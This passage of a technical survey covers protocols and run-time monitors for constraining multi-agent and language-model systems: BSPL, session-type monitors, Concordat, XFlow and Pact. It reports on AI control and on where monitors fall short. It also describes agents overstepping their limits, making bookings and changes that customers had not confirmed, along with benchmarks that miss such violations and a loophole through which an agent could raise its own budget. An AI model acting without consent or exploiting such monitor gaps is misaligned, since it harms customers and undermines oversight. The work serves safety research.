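The exact equivalence does not hold for queues. A matching top-down method would have to decide exactly when one local protocol can replace another, which no algorithm can do for queues. For example, the two agents that greet each other before reading work with queues, but no global protocol projects to them.

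### When a fourth agent joins

For live systems, the choice between the methods thus depends on practical matters. Suppose the company wants Executor to report each deployment or rollback to a new agent, Auditor. With the top-down method, the owner of the global protocol adds one exchange at the end of each branch. Projection then gives Executor and Auditor new local protocols but leaves Planner's and Reviewer's unchanged, so only two programs need checking. With the bottom-up method, the suppliers of Executor and Auditor each provide a local protocol, and someone has to check the whole group again.

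The top-down method needs somebody with the authority to tell every supplier what its agent must do. Bottom-up checking instead requires every supplier to disclose its local protocol to whoever runs the check, which competing companies may find easier to agree to.

But without a global protocol, there is no record of what the group is meant to do. Three agents that never send anything are safe, free of deadlocks and live. The group in which Reviewer always sends "approved", whatever Planner decides, also has these properties. Protocol fidelity cannot expose either problem, because there is no global protocol to compare the agents with. The designer has to write each rule as a separate formula, and the model checker will not test any rule the designer forgets.

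Pischke and Yoshida point out that a global protocol also serves as documentation. Synthesis can produce one afterwards, but people may not be able to read it. For the binary counter with seven roles, local protocols with a total size of 107 gave a global protocol of size 605. In another test, Pischke and Yoshida projected a global protocol of size 63 and then synthesised a new one from the resulting local protocols, which had the same behaviour but a size of 2,681. They recommend working top-down when a protocol exists or someone is designing one, and bottom-up when only the programs are available. Writing the global protocol first also helps with a rule such as "nothing is deployed before the reviewer approves", because the person responsible for the rule can read two lines and notice that an approval is missing.

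## Fourth view: constrain agents by the information they hold, not by message order

The first three views all specify the order of messages. Munindar Singh, Amit Chopra and colleagues think this creates the projection problem. In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020) argue that no observer sees everything in a group of autonomous agents, and that protocols written from such an observer's viewpoint either cannot be followed or rule out harmless behaviour. They want designers to state what the sender of each message must know and leave the order open.

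One of their examples is a purchase. A buyer requests an item, after which the buyer may pay and the seller may ship, in either order or at the same time. With arrows, the designer has to write two branches:

```
Buyer→Seller: request. (  Buyer→Seller: payment.   Seller→Buyer: shipment.  0
                        + Seller→Buyer: shipment.  Buyer→Seller: payment.   0 )
```

Scribble, a protocol language based on session types, rejects the protocol because its branches start with different senders, so no single role makes the choice. But no choice is needed, because after the request the buyer knows enough to pay and the seller knows enough to ship, and the two messages can cross without harm. In the course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, Singh (2025) calls control flow "impossible between mutually autonomous parties", because neither party controls the other.

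### Messages with marked parameters

Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, introduced the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which has no sequences, choices or loops. A protocol is a set of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and some parameters. Every parameter of a message has one of three markings:

- "in": the sender must already know the value from an earlier message.
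- "out": the sender fixes the value by sending this message, and must not know a value yet.
- "nil": the sender must not know a value, and the message does not supply one. A reminder could mark the answer "nil", so that nobody sends it after the answer has arrived.

One or more parameters form the key, which identifies an enactment, meaning one run of the protocol. Within an enactment, a parameter's value never changes. The approval protocol looks like this, with a fourth message that stands for carrying out the decision:

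```
Approval {
  roles       Planner, Reviewer, Executor
  parameters  out ID key, out decision, out approval, out status

  Planner  → Executor: instruct [out ID, out decision]
  Planner  → Reviewer: consult  [in ID,  in decision]
  Reviewer → Executor: approve  [in ID,  in decision, out approval]
  Executor → Planner:  execute  [in ID,  in decision, in approval, out status]
}
```

The decision is now a value, "deploy" or "rollback", so the protocol needs no branches. The messages could be listed in any order. An enactment is complete when all four parameters at the top have values.

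Singh (2012), in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, defines when a role may send a message m. Let H be the role's own record of the messages it has sent and received. Then every parameter x of m must satisfy one of these conditions:

```
x is "in",            and H has a value for x under m's key, which m repeats
x is "out" or "nil",  and H has no value for x under m's key
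```

A role may receive messages at any time. At the start nobody knows any values, so only `instruct` can be sent. If Planner sends it with ID 7 and the decision "deploy", Planner then knows both values and can consult Reviewer. Reviewer can then approve, but has to repeat the decision "deploy". Executor cannot send `execute` until its record contains an approval. The single marking "in approval" expresses the rule that nothing is deployed without approval.

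The check uses only H, so it is local by definition. Projecting the protocol onto a role means keeping the messages that the role sends or receives, so Reviewer's local protocol consists of `consult` and `approve`. Chopra and colleagues call projections in BSPL "trivial".

Deleting Planner's message to Reviewer still breaks the protocol, but less dangerously. In the ordered version, Reviewer had to guess which approval to send. Here it never receives the ID or the decision, so it isn't allowed to send anything, and Executor never gets permission to act.

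### Which orders become possible

In the session-type version, Executor has to read Planner's decision before Reviewer's approval. In BSPL, the approval may arrive first. It contains the ID and the decision, so Executor can act on it immediately, and `instruct` adds nothing new when it arrives. For each decision, the session-type version allows four orders of events and BSPL allows five, not counting `execute`, which the session-type version does not have.

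Repetition makes a bigger difference, because BSPL gives each repetition a new ID instead of using a loop. If Planner issues decisions 7 and 8, Reviewer may approve 8 first, and Executor may carry it out while 7 is still waiting. The ordered loop forbids this because Reviewer has to answer one message before reading the next. The loop also failed with mailboxes and with unordered delivery, but the BSPL version works with both because no agent has to receive one message before another.

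### What the local check cannot guarantee

A role knows whether it has fixed a parameter itself, but not whether another role is doing so at the same moment. Singh calls a protocol safe if no enactment can give a parameter two values. This is narrower than the general notion of a safety property. The following protocol, Abrupt Cancel, is unsafe:

```
Buyer  → Seller: order  [out ID, out item]
Buyer  → Seller: cancel [in ID,  in item, out outcome]
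Seller → Buyer:  goods  [in ID,  in item, out outcome]
```

Once the order has arrived, the buyer can cancel and the seller can send the goods. If these messages cross, both agents have followed the rules, but the purchase has two outcomes. A designer could repair this by letting only the seller decide the outcome, so that the buyer can only ask to cancel. In general, Singh requires conflicting paths to branch at an earlier point that one role controls. BSPL can therefore do without a single decider only when actions are compatible, like payment and shipment.

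A protocol is live if, whatever the agents have sent so far, some finite series of permitted messages can still complete the enactment. In Singh's main example, a buyer who accepts an offer gives the seller an address, the seller passes it to a shipper, and the shipper's delivery fixes the outcome. If the protocol lacked the seller's message to the shipper, it would not be live, because after an acceptance the shipper would never learn the address and could not deliver. The buyer could still complete an enactment by rejecting the offer, so testing only rejections would not reveal the fault.

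Liveness requires only that a way to finish exists. BSPL specifies what agents may send but doesn't require them to send anything, so a Reviewer that stops answering breaks no rule. The group writes obligations separately, as commitments. For example, accepting an offer can commit the buyer to pay if the seller delivers by a deadline.

To check both properties, Singh translates the protocol into logical formulas for a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. Formula C describes the runs that the markings permit, and E is true when the enactment is complete. S is true when two messages fixing the same parameter have both been sent. L is true when the agents have sent everything they may send and all of it has arrived, but some parameter still has no value.

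```
safe:  C ∧ S has no solution
live:  C ∧ E has a solution, and C ∧ L has none
```

The purchase protocol takes 99 clauses, and the largest of the six protocols Singh lists takes 207. The solver only has to consider finitely many events, because repetition happens in separate enactments. This avoids the unlimited message sequences that made ordered protocols undecidable when two roles could choose.

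### Five languages compared

In a tutorial for programming-language researchers, Chopra and Singh (2020), in *Programming for Autonomy*, called BSPL a "superior alternative to session types". The group's detailed case is the comparison that Chopra and colleagues published the same year. It covers Scribble, two languages that describe protocols as sets of message sequences (Trace-C and Trace-F), one based on nested state machines (HAPN), and BSPL:

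| Criterion | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping enactments | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Consistent values within an enactment | No | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Support for commitments | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Agents can act concurrently | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| An agent can join unrelated protocols | No | No | No | No | Yes |
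| Asynchronous messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unordered delivery | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In one test case, a buyer accepts an offer and then instructs a bank to pay the seller. The bank's transfer may reach the seller before the acceptance does, even with FIFO channels. Trace-C and Trace-F reject this protocol. Scribble accepts it, but makes the seller wait for the acceptance before reading the transfer. Chopra and colleagues object that the seller may want to handle the transfer first.

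BSPL's perfect score is weak evidence that it is better overall, because its designers chose criteria that follow from their own view of what a multi-agent system should be. They did get comments on drafts from researchers behind Scribble and Trace-F. They acknowledge that the criteria leave out program verification and support for popular programming languages, where Scribble is strong.

Some of the judgments about session types are also out of date or open to dispute. Sprout's protocols with data can require an offer to name the same item as the request. Li and Wies found that some ordered protocols can be implemented with unordered delivery. Session types can give each conversation its own channels, so one program can take part in several conversations.

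BSPL is also hard to write. Chopra and colleagues report that HAPN's designers found BSPL "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), from the BSPL group, compares it to an assembly language. In an abstract in EMAS's *Programme*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio present a tool that generates BSPL protocols, because designers find it difficult to anticipate the parameters and all the acceptable orders.

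### When order is the safety rule

The following reply is constructed from session-type research and is not a published answer to the group. Its main point is that designers sometimes need to control message order. Suppose Planner orders a deployment with ID 7, notices a fault, and orders a rollback with ID 8. If the approval for 8 arrives first, Executor rolls back and then deploys the faulty version. Yet every message is consistent with its markings, and the protocol is safe and live in Singh's sense. The ordered loop prevents this because Executor has to finish with one decision before it reads the next.

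BSPL can express such an order through an extra parameter. In Singh's fast-food example, paying produces a token that the delivery message needs as an "in" parameter. Similarly, the designer could put the rollback in the same enactment as the deployment and mark `status` as "in", so that Planner can order the rollback only after learning that the deployment has happened. But the designer has to remember to add this parameter. Without it, the order is unconstrained and neither check reports a problem. An ordered protocol instead forbids whatever its text does not allow, which can cause delays but is usually the better default for a safety rule.

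More possible orders also mean more cases for programmers to consider. Chopra and Singh (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming*, count 658 enactments of a purchase protocol with only six messages, and present this as flexibility. In one, the seller ships the goods straight after making an offer, before the buyer accepts. Some sellers may want this, but the others must rule it out in their own agent's program.

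The reply's other point is that, with session types, a type checker can catch a program that leaves out a message another role needs. BSPL programs usually rely on an adapter, a library between the agent and the network that offers the agent only the messages its record allows. According to *Toolsuite*, an adapter called Kiko can guarantee a sequential agent's compliance before the program runs. However, an agent that never sends anything also complies, so compliance doesn't ensure that an agent sends the messages other roles need.

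BSPL suits the rule that nothing is deployed before the reviewer approves, because the marking on `execute` encodes the rule directly and Executor can check it on its own. An ordered protocol is better suited to rules about the order of separate deployments.

### The case for language-model agents

In July 2025, Chopra (2025) recommended information protocols to a W3C group on agent protocols as a possible basis for a standard. A month later, Chopra and Singh called the unreliability of language models a "stumbling block" for agents that act on someone's behalf. They also criticised frameworks such as LangGraph and AutoGen for running agents as steps in a centrally controlled workflow. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent represent different parties, so neither can simply assign tasks to the other.

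Chopra made a similar case for a panel at the 2026 workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS), which discussed what researchers there and developers of language-model agents could learn from each other. A slide by Chopra in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI* describes formal, declarative protocols as flexible "hard guardrails" and orchestration in natural language as ambiguous "soft guardrails". The difference matters for approvals because a model can ignore a prompt that tells it to wait, but it cannot send a message that its adapter withholds. However, orchestration can also be formal, as ZipperGen's language shows.

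The group has tried its approach on the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents that has no formal specification. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) rewrote the protocol's checkout part in Langshaw, a higher-level language that compiles to BSPL. This exposed an unstated assumption that the customer's agent waits for each answer before sending its next request. If the agent changes an order and then completes it without waiting, the merchant may process the completion first and place the wrong order.

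Their customer agent completed checkouts with Google's sample server. The agent took 97 lines of code, plus 163 for a bridge to the server, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. But the agents in this test shared a central server that tracked the protocol's state. If the customer sends both "complete" and "cancel", that server can settle the conflict by accepting whichever arrives first, which is simpler than resolving it between independent agents.

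In *Ahoy*, Joshi, Singh and Chopra tested BSPL with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. At each step, Kiko works out which messages the agent may send. The model receives this list along with the user's goal, the message history and an explanation of BSPL. It picks a message and fills in the "out" parameters, and Kiko checks the result before sending it. In the longest test, one agent bought goods under one protocol while arranging their packing under another. It sent 20 messages in 70 seconds without mixing up values between the two protocols.

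Across seven scenarios and 50 model calls, Kiko never had to reject a message. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the model chose from a list that contained only permitted messages. Joshi and colleagues did not compare these results with those of a model without the adapter, and they tested no other models. The protocol also leaves the content of decisions to the model. In one scenario the agent bought a trolley within its budget of $29.99, but no marking would have stopped it from accepting a higher price.

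## Fifth view: enforce each agent's part while it runs

Most guarantees in the earlier views depend on checking or generating each agent's program before the system starts. A language model has no program text to check. We can't tell from its weights whether it will call the deployment tool before the approval arrives, and even if it waited in a hundred tests, it might not wait the next time.

ZipperGen avoids this problem by calling the model only for single steps inside a fixed program. In many other agents, the model decides at every turn which tool to call or whom to message. Supporters of the fifth view therefore put software between such an agent and everything it can affect, to block steps that its local protocol forbids.

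### A monitor for every agent

The theory is older than language-model agents. *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends work they first presented in 2013. It deals with networks in which different organisations write the programs, some in languages that no session type checker supports. The designer projects the global protocol as usual, then puts each local protocol into a monitor between one agent and the network. An agent whose program has passed a type checker does not need a monitor.

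The monitor tracks its agent's current state in the local protocol and checks every message to or from the agent. If the protocol allows the message, the monitor lets it through and moves to the next state. Otherwise, it deletes the message and stays in the same state.

Monitors can also check values. In Bocchi and colleagues' main example, a customer logs in at a cash machine, and the bank's server then repeatedly sends the balance and waits for a withdrawal, a deposit or the end of the session. The protocol requires that the balance is never negative and that no withdrawal exceeds it. If the server reports a balance of –100, its monitor deletes the message.

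Bocchi and colleagues prove four main results:

- Local safety: an agent together with its monitor always complies with the local protocol, whatever the agent tries to do.
- Global safety: if every agent has a monitor, the network complies with all the local protocols at once.
- Transparency: an agent that already complies behaves in the same way with a monitor as without one, and so does a whole network of such agents.
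- Session fidelity: the flow of messages through the network also follows the global protocol.

Without transparency, a monitor could achieve safety simply by deleting everything its agent sent.

If messages can change in transit, agents can satisfy global safety but violate session fidelity. Suppose Planner sends Executor "deploy" and an attacker changes it to "rollback". Both agents have followed their local protocols, but they are now in different branches. Bocchi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the network delivers messages unaltered.

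Session fidelity is weaker than protocol fidelity. It means that the network does nothing the protocol forbids, but some executions in the protocol may never happen. If Reviewer answers "deploy" with "approve-rollback", the monitor deletes the approval, and Reviewer carries on as though the message had been sent. Executor never receives the wrong approval, but it may wait forever for the right one. Bocchi and colleagues leave better responses to errors, such as halting the session or substituting a legal message, to future work.

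Monitors are also subject to the limits of projection. In the broken approval protocol, Reviewer's monitor has no more information about Planner's choice than Reviewer does, so it cannot tell a right approval from a wrong one.

For rules about values, the sender and receiver must also both know every value in the rule. Suppose Planner gives Reviewer a spending limit, and Reviewer then sends Executor a budget that must stay below it. Executor's monitor has to check the budget itself, but it can't because it never received the limit. A type checker could instead approve Reviewer's program in advance, so that Executor could trust the budget. A central supervisor that saw all messages could also compare the budget with the limit.

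### Agents that nobody can inspect

Bocchi and colleagues still describe each agent as a program in a formal language. Van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre (2023), in *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols*, assume much less, which brings their theory closer to language models. They treat agents as black boxes, whose messages an observer can see but whose code may be unknown. They assume that an agent does not compute forever without communicating, is never free to choose between sending and receiving, and does nothing after it has finished. A language model that can either send a message or wait for one breaks the second assumption, unless the software around it removes that choice.

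These monitors also exchange messages. When a choice affects an agent that did not see it, the monitor of an agent that did see it passes the choice on. In the broken approval protocol, Executor's monitor would report to Reviewer whether Planner had sent "deploy" or "rollback". This repairs the protocol with one control message, whereas ZipperGen adds two.

In an example from van den Heuvel and colleagues, a server tells a client either to log in or to quit, and an authorisation service has to learn which. The monitors of the server and the client both report the choice to the service, whose own monitor signals an error if the reports differ. A similar comparison could expose a Planner that told Executor one thing and Reviewer another.

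When one of these monitors finds a wrong message, it replaces its agent with an error signal, which spreads until the whole network has stopped. This is a cautious way to enforce a safety rule, but one wrong message from one model would end the run for every agent. By the main theorem, if every monitored agent plays its role correctly, the network follows the protocol and no error occurs. Playing a role correctly includes sending each message when it is due, and nobody can prove in advance that a language model will do so. The theorem therefore guarantees little for such agents, though the monitors still catch wrong messages.

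A monitor is also of little use if the agent can turn it off. *NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, 2026) moves the monitors onto network switches, out of reach of the machines they watch. It turns each local protocol into a table, where each row lists the current state, a sender, a receiver, a message label and the state that follows if such a message arrives. The switch rejects any message that matches no row.

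Switches have little memory, so NEST's monitors must accept or reject each message immediately and cannot hold back one that arrives early. In a bookshop example, one service collects answers from two others. Its program reads them in a fixed order, but the monitor's table accepts them in either order because the network may deliver either one first. Larsen and colleagues prove that the monitors never reject a message if all machines follow the protocol. The proof assumes a network that loses no messages, so NEST adds further checks for real networks.

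### Executor's part as a table of tools

A table like NEST's can also control what a language model does, with tools in place of some of the messages. Suppose Executor is a model with three tools: `read_status`, which changes nothing, `start_deployment` and `start_rollback`. Its local protocol then becomes:

| State | Tools on offer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | `read_status` | "deploy" from Planner → Deployment proposed; "rollback" from Planner → Rollback proposed |
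| Deployment proposed | `read_status` | "approve-deploy" from Reviewer → Deployment approved |
| Rollback proposed | `read_status` | "approve-rollback" from Reviewer → Rollback approved |
| Deployment approved | `read_status`, `start_deployment` | `start_deployment` → Finished |
| Rollback approved | `read_status`, `start_rollback` | `start_rollback` → Finished |
| Finished | none | none |

The software around the model reads each message when the state requires it, then updates the state. In the looping version of the protocol, `start_deployment` would lead back to the first row.

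Suppose Planner sends "deploy" and adds that Reviewer has already agreed. A model with all its tools might act on this claim and deploy. Here the model has no deployment tool until Reviewer's own message arrives, so it cannot deploy based on Planner's claim alone.

### Concordat

Sikaroudi built Concordat, a Python library, on this principle. The developer writes an agent as a class, in which each method is a tool, and marks in which state the tool is available and where it leads. Concordat collects these marks into a protocol with five parts:

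```
S     a finite set of states
A     a finite set of actions
s₀    the initial state
F     the final states
δ     for a state s and an action a: the states to which a can lead from s
```

Sikaroudi's example is an agent that handles refunds. It first verifies the customer's identity, then moves to "verified" or "denied" depending on the result. From "verified" it can propose a refund, which only a person can approve or reject.

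When a developer defines the class, Concordat rejects the protocol unless it is well formed:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no further actions.
3. Every allowed action leads somewhere.
4. Every state is reachable from the start.
5. Every state has a path to a final state.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends, but the model may still never take the path that exists.

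On every turn, Concordat gives the model a list of only the tools that the current state allows. It also turns off parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state where the previous one ended. If the model calls a tool that isn't on the list, it gets an error message and the tool does not run. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi therefore added a note to the prompt explaining that the available tools change, and each result now ends with a list of the next actions.

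Agents also have budgets of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, Concordat subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first one's budget, so they cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing off work. Sikaroudi has since fixed this.

Concordat also checks subclasses, which developers use to specialise an existing agent. Suppose someone extends the refund agent with a tool called `instant_refund` that goes directly from the start to "refunded". Concordat follows every path through the new protocol and keeps a set K of the states the original agent could be in at that point, much like the sets in the subset construction. If the original also has an action, that action moves K forward; a new action leaves K unchanged. When the subclass enters a state that exists in the original,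 that state must be in K. After `instant_refund`, K still contains only the start, so Concordat rejects the subclass. It also requires that every decision reserved for a person stays reserved.

The comparison covers only the names of states and actions, not what the code does. If the new tool paid out the money but left the agent in its current state, it would pass.

### Customers who push back

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe every booking, change or refund and get an explicit "yes" before carrying it out. The standard agent has this policy in its prompt and can always use every tool. The Concordat agent is the same, except that its protocol has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and it can use tools that change the database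 only in "confirmed". A customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" puts the agent in "confirmed", and any other customer message returns it to "chatting".

Neither agent broke the rule with the benchmark's cooperative customers, so Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to resist the first request to confirm each change, for example by saying "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking". They were to agree only if the agent asked again, so an agent that asked twice could still complete every task.

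| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Attempts with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three runs through the tasks. In one gpt-4.1 conversation, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and answered the request for confirmation with the sentence above. The standard agent then created a booking the customer had not asked for. The Concordat agent replied that it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the right change.

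Concordat's violation counts are zero by definition. The software that unlocks the tools and the measure that counts violations use the same test for a yes, so the count had to be zero if the software worked. A customer who said "yes, but not that one" would also unlock the tools, and the resulting change would not be counted as a violation. The standard agent's figures are the informative ones. Sikaroudi read the customer's last message before 49 of that agent's unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases the customer had either pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

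The difference in tasks passed between the Concordat agent and the standard agent was not statistically significant for either model, but the Concordat agent passed seven fewer with Haiku, and a test of this size cannot rule out a moderate loss. In 11 of the 13 attempts that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking, and with gpt-4.1 the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one. The model had changed too, so the instructions may not be the reason.

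τ-bench missed most of the violations it could have caught. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still got full marks for 8 of them. The benchmark mainly compares the final database with the expected one, and a change made over the customer's objection leaves the same entry as one made with consent. Developers who look only at such scores would not notice that their agent ignores the rule.

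The experiment shows that a prompt is a weak way to enforce a local protocol and that withholding tools can work better. It used a single agent with two states and did not test projecting the local protocol from a multiparty protocol, which Sikaroudi lists as future work.

### XFlow

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies run-time enforcement to workflows with several agents. The workflow's author writes a document that combines prose instructions for each agent with short blocks of code containing the rules that the software enforces. A compiler checks these blocks for errors, such as references to stages that do not exist, and a central program then runs the workflow.

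Agents affect each other through shared values, which XFlow calls symbols. For each stage, the author lists which symbols an agent may read and which it may write. A value an agent writes starts as proposed. It becomes validated once it has the right type and the agent is confirmed to have permission to write it. It becomes committed once any further conditions are met, such as approval by a person. Later stages can rely only on committed values.

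For the approval protocol, Planner would write a symbol `decision` and Reviewer a symbol `approval`, and Executor's stage would start only once both were committed. This resembles the "in" parameters of BSPL, except that one program holds all the values. XFlow therefore needs no projection, but all the agents must run under the same system. The author also has to divide the work by hand, and if Reviewer's stage does not list `decision` as a symbol it reads, Reviewer must again guess what Planner decided.

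Li, Peng and colleagues tested XFlow on τ³-bench, a later version of the same benchmark, by wrapping it around a standard agent. They also extracted rules from the benchmark's policies and measured how often the agent complied with them:

| Model and domain | Tasks passed, without → with XFlow | Compliant, without → with XFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 65.5% → 63.2% | 96.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 61.2% → 62.0% | 91.8% → 100% |
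| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 56.1% → 56.1% | 77.2% → 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 99.1% → 100% | 63.7% → 100% |

Compliance rose in all six comparisons, while the share of tasks passed changed little. The largest gain was for DeepSeek in the telecom domain, where the standard agent solved nearly every task but broke a rule in more than a third of them. Most other gains are small. In the airline domain, six percentage points is about three tasks. The paper also reports a rate for attempts that both passed and complied, but in every row it is the product of the other two rates, which would be correct only if passing and complying were independent.

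As with Concordat, part of the improvement is built in, because the protocol enforces the kind of constraint that the measure counts. But three of the six scores stay below 100%, so the enforced constraints do not completely match the measured ones.

One of the violations depends on how confirmation is defined. The standard agent asked a customer to confirm a passenger's date of birth. The customer said yes and told the agent to just update the name, and the agent did. Li, Peng and colleagues count this as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date but not the change. Concordat's keyword test would have accepted the reply, and many people would probably say the customer had agreed to the change.

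XFlow also raised scores by one to two and a half points on questions about long documents and on software repairs. The software task, like the airline test, used XFlow around a single agent, so it provides no evidence about rules that several agents have to keep together.

### Bad choices among permitted moves

A monitor that blocks forbidden actions still leaves the model to choose among the permitted ones. In the airline test, a single "yes" from the customer allows the agent to use every tool that changes the database. An agent could describe a downgrade, get the customer's consent and then book a different flight, and Concordat would not block it. A designer can tie each confirmation to one particular change, but a model would be of little use if the constraints removed all its choices.

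The approval protocol has the same problem once Reviewer is allowed to refuse. Its monitor accepts either answer after "deploy", so a Reviewer that approves everything without reading it still complies. If the agents work for different companies, Reviewer may even have a good reason to do this.

In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) raise the objection by asking, "why would any agent follow this protocol?" They answer with a choreographic language, also called Pact, in which the protocol includes the agents' interests so that a designer can analyse it as a game.

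They start with the familiar buyer and bookseller, where the seller looks up the price and the buyer accepts if it is within budget. A seller acting in its own interest might instead raise the price for a keen buyer, and a buyer might refuse a bad deal that it could afford. Pact makes three additions:

- Choices: the seller picks any price, and the buyer picks yes or no.
- Utilities: both sides value money, and the buyer also values the quality of the book. The protocol names quality as something the buyer cares about but does not say how much, because a buyer would have reason to lie about that.
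- Nature variables: the quality of the book is a fact about the world that neither side decides. Each side adds its own beliefs about how likely a good book is.

In simplified notation, the protocol now looks like this:

```
World chooses quality                     Seller sees it, Buyer does not
Buyer → Seller: title
Seller chooses price
Seller → Buyer: price
Buyer chooses yes or no, and tells Seller
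if yes:  Buyer pays the price and gets the book
```

The game can show that no book will ever be sold, even when the choreography is free of deadlocks and both agents follow it exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good book is worth $20 to the buyer, a bad one is worth $4, and half of all books are good. If the seller asks $15 whatever the quality, the buyer would pay $15 for something worth $12 on average, so it does better to refuse.

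Gopinathan and colleagues wrote a solver that computes how each side should act when it models the other's reasoning to a limited depth. At the lowest level, the buyer treats a high price as a sign of quality, so it is more likely to accept as the price rises. A seller that anticipates this charges a high price for every book. At deeper levels, the buyer trusts the price less. This reproduces part of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a classic result in economics about markets where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

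A designer could examine Reviewer in the same way, by modeling its choice between approving and refusing and what it gains from each. If Reviewer's operator earned a fee for every completed deployment and paid nothing for failures, the analysis would show that approving everything pays best. The designer would then fix the problem by changing the payments, since no monitor could detect it.

Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary. They have not yet formally defined what a Pact program means or proved that the translation into a game is correct. The solver does not compute equilibria, in which no side could gain by changing only its own behaviour, and it cannot yet check whether honest participation is each agent's best option. The one worked result concerns idealised players whose beliefs the analyst supplies, and a language model acting for a bookseller may not reason as those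 players do.

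## Which safety rules can be divided among agents

A message protocol specifies in detail what agents send each other, while a safety rule only excludes some behaviour, such as deploying without approval or jointly spending more than $100. A designer can write a protocol whose executions all obey the rule and then divide the protocol among the agents. This method works for safety rules in general, with one caveat about the order of events. Dividing the rule directly would leave the agents free to work in any way the rule permits, but many ordinary rules cannot be divided directly.

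### From a protocol to a rule

Let S be the set of executions that obey a safety rule. Agents that implement a global protocol G cannot break the rule if S contains all of L(G), because they can complete any partial run, and fidelity keeps the complete run in L(G).

The argument requires only the half of fidelity that says the agents produce no executions outside L(G), so they need not produce every execution in it. Bocchi and colleagues' monitors therefore also preserve safety rules, because they keep every partial run within the protocol, even if the agents never use some of its branches.

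However, L(G) contains more orderings than the text of the protocol suggests. Suppose the rule is that A acts before B, and the designer writes A's action on the first line and B's on the second. If no message passes from A to B, B can still act first. The rule holds for the text as written but not for all of L(G), so the argument fails. Similarly, in the approval protocol, Reviewer can approve a deployment before Executor has read "deploy".

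Checking only the written order is enough if, for every execution in S, S also contains every reordering that scheduling and network delay could produce from it. Otherwise, the designer has to check the reorderings as well, or add messages that fix the order. In the example, A can send B a message after acting, and B can wait for that message before acting.

### An exact test for private actions

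Now suppose there is no protocol, and no agent sees what the others do. Let S be the set of behaviours that the rule permits. For each agent i, let Sᵢ contain everything that i does in some permitted behaviour, with the other agents' actions erased. If each agent follows its own Sᵢ, the group can produce

```
mix(S) = all behaviours w such that, for every agent i, i's part of w is in Sᵢ
```

The set mix(S) always includes S. The rule divides without loss if and only if mix(S) = S, meaning that every mix of locally permitted behaviours, in any order, is also globally permitted.

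If the test fails, no choice of local rules can divide the global rule without loss. A division without loss must allow each agent i everything in Sᵢ, since otherwise it would forbid something the global rule permits. But it then also allows every mix, including those the global rule forbids.

The rule "Planner never deletes backups and Executor never emails customers" passes the test. "Planner and Executor never both edit the configuration file" fails. It allows either agent to edit the file if the other does not, so the mix includes a behaviour in which both edit it. "A acts before B acts" also fails, because the mix includes both orders.

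The deployment rule also cannot be divided if Reviewer's approval is a private action. Reviewer may approve and Executor may deploy, but neither agent's local rule requires the approval to come first. If Reviewer sends the approval to Executor as a message, Executor sees both events and can follow the rule on its own. Whether a rule can be divided therefore depends on what the agents can see.

Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, give an exact test for agents that share some events. It extends a result for two agents in *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2009). The task is a finite state machine, and a shared event happens only when all the agents that share it are ready. Projecting the task onto each agent and recombining the results always allows at least the original task. It allows nothing more,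 and leaves the same options open at every step, exactly when four conditions hold:

- Choice: if two events are possible at the same point, some agent takes part in both, or they can happen in either order.
- Order: if one event can directly follow another, some agent takes part in both, or the reverse order is also possible and allows the same continuations.
- Mixing: agents that meet at a shared event cannot combine parts of different permitted sequences into a forbidden one.
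- Ambiguity: if the same event can lead an agent to two positions that it cannot tell apart, both allow it the same continuations.

The rule "A acts before B acts" violates the order condition. Karimadini and Lin fix this by letting one agent take part in both events, so here B also takes part in A's action. Checking the conditions takes time exponential in the number of agents, and Karimadini and Lin value them mainly for showing designers where to add shared events. The results do not apply directly to agents with message queues, where a message is sent and received at different times.

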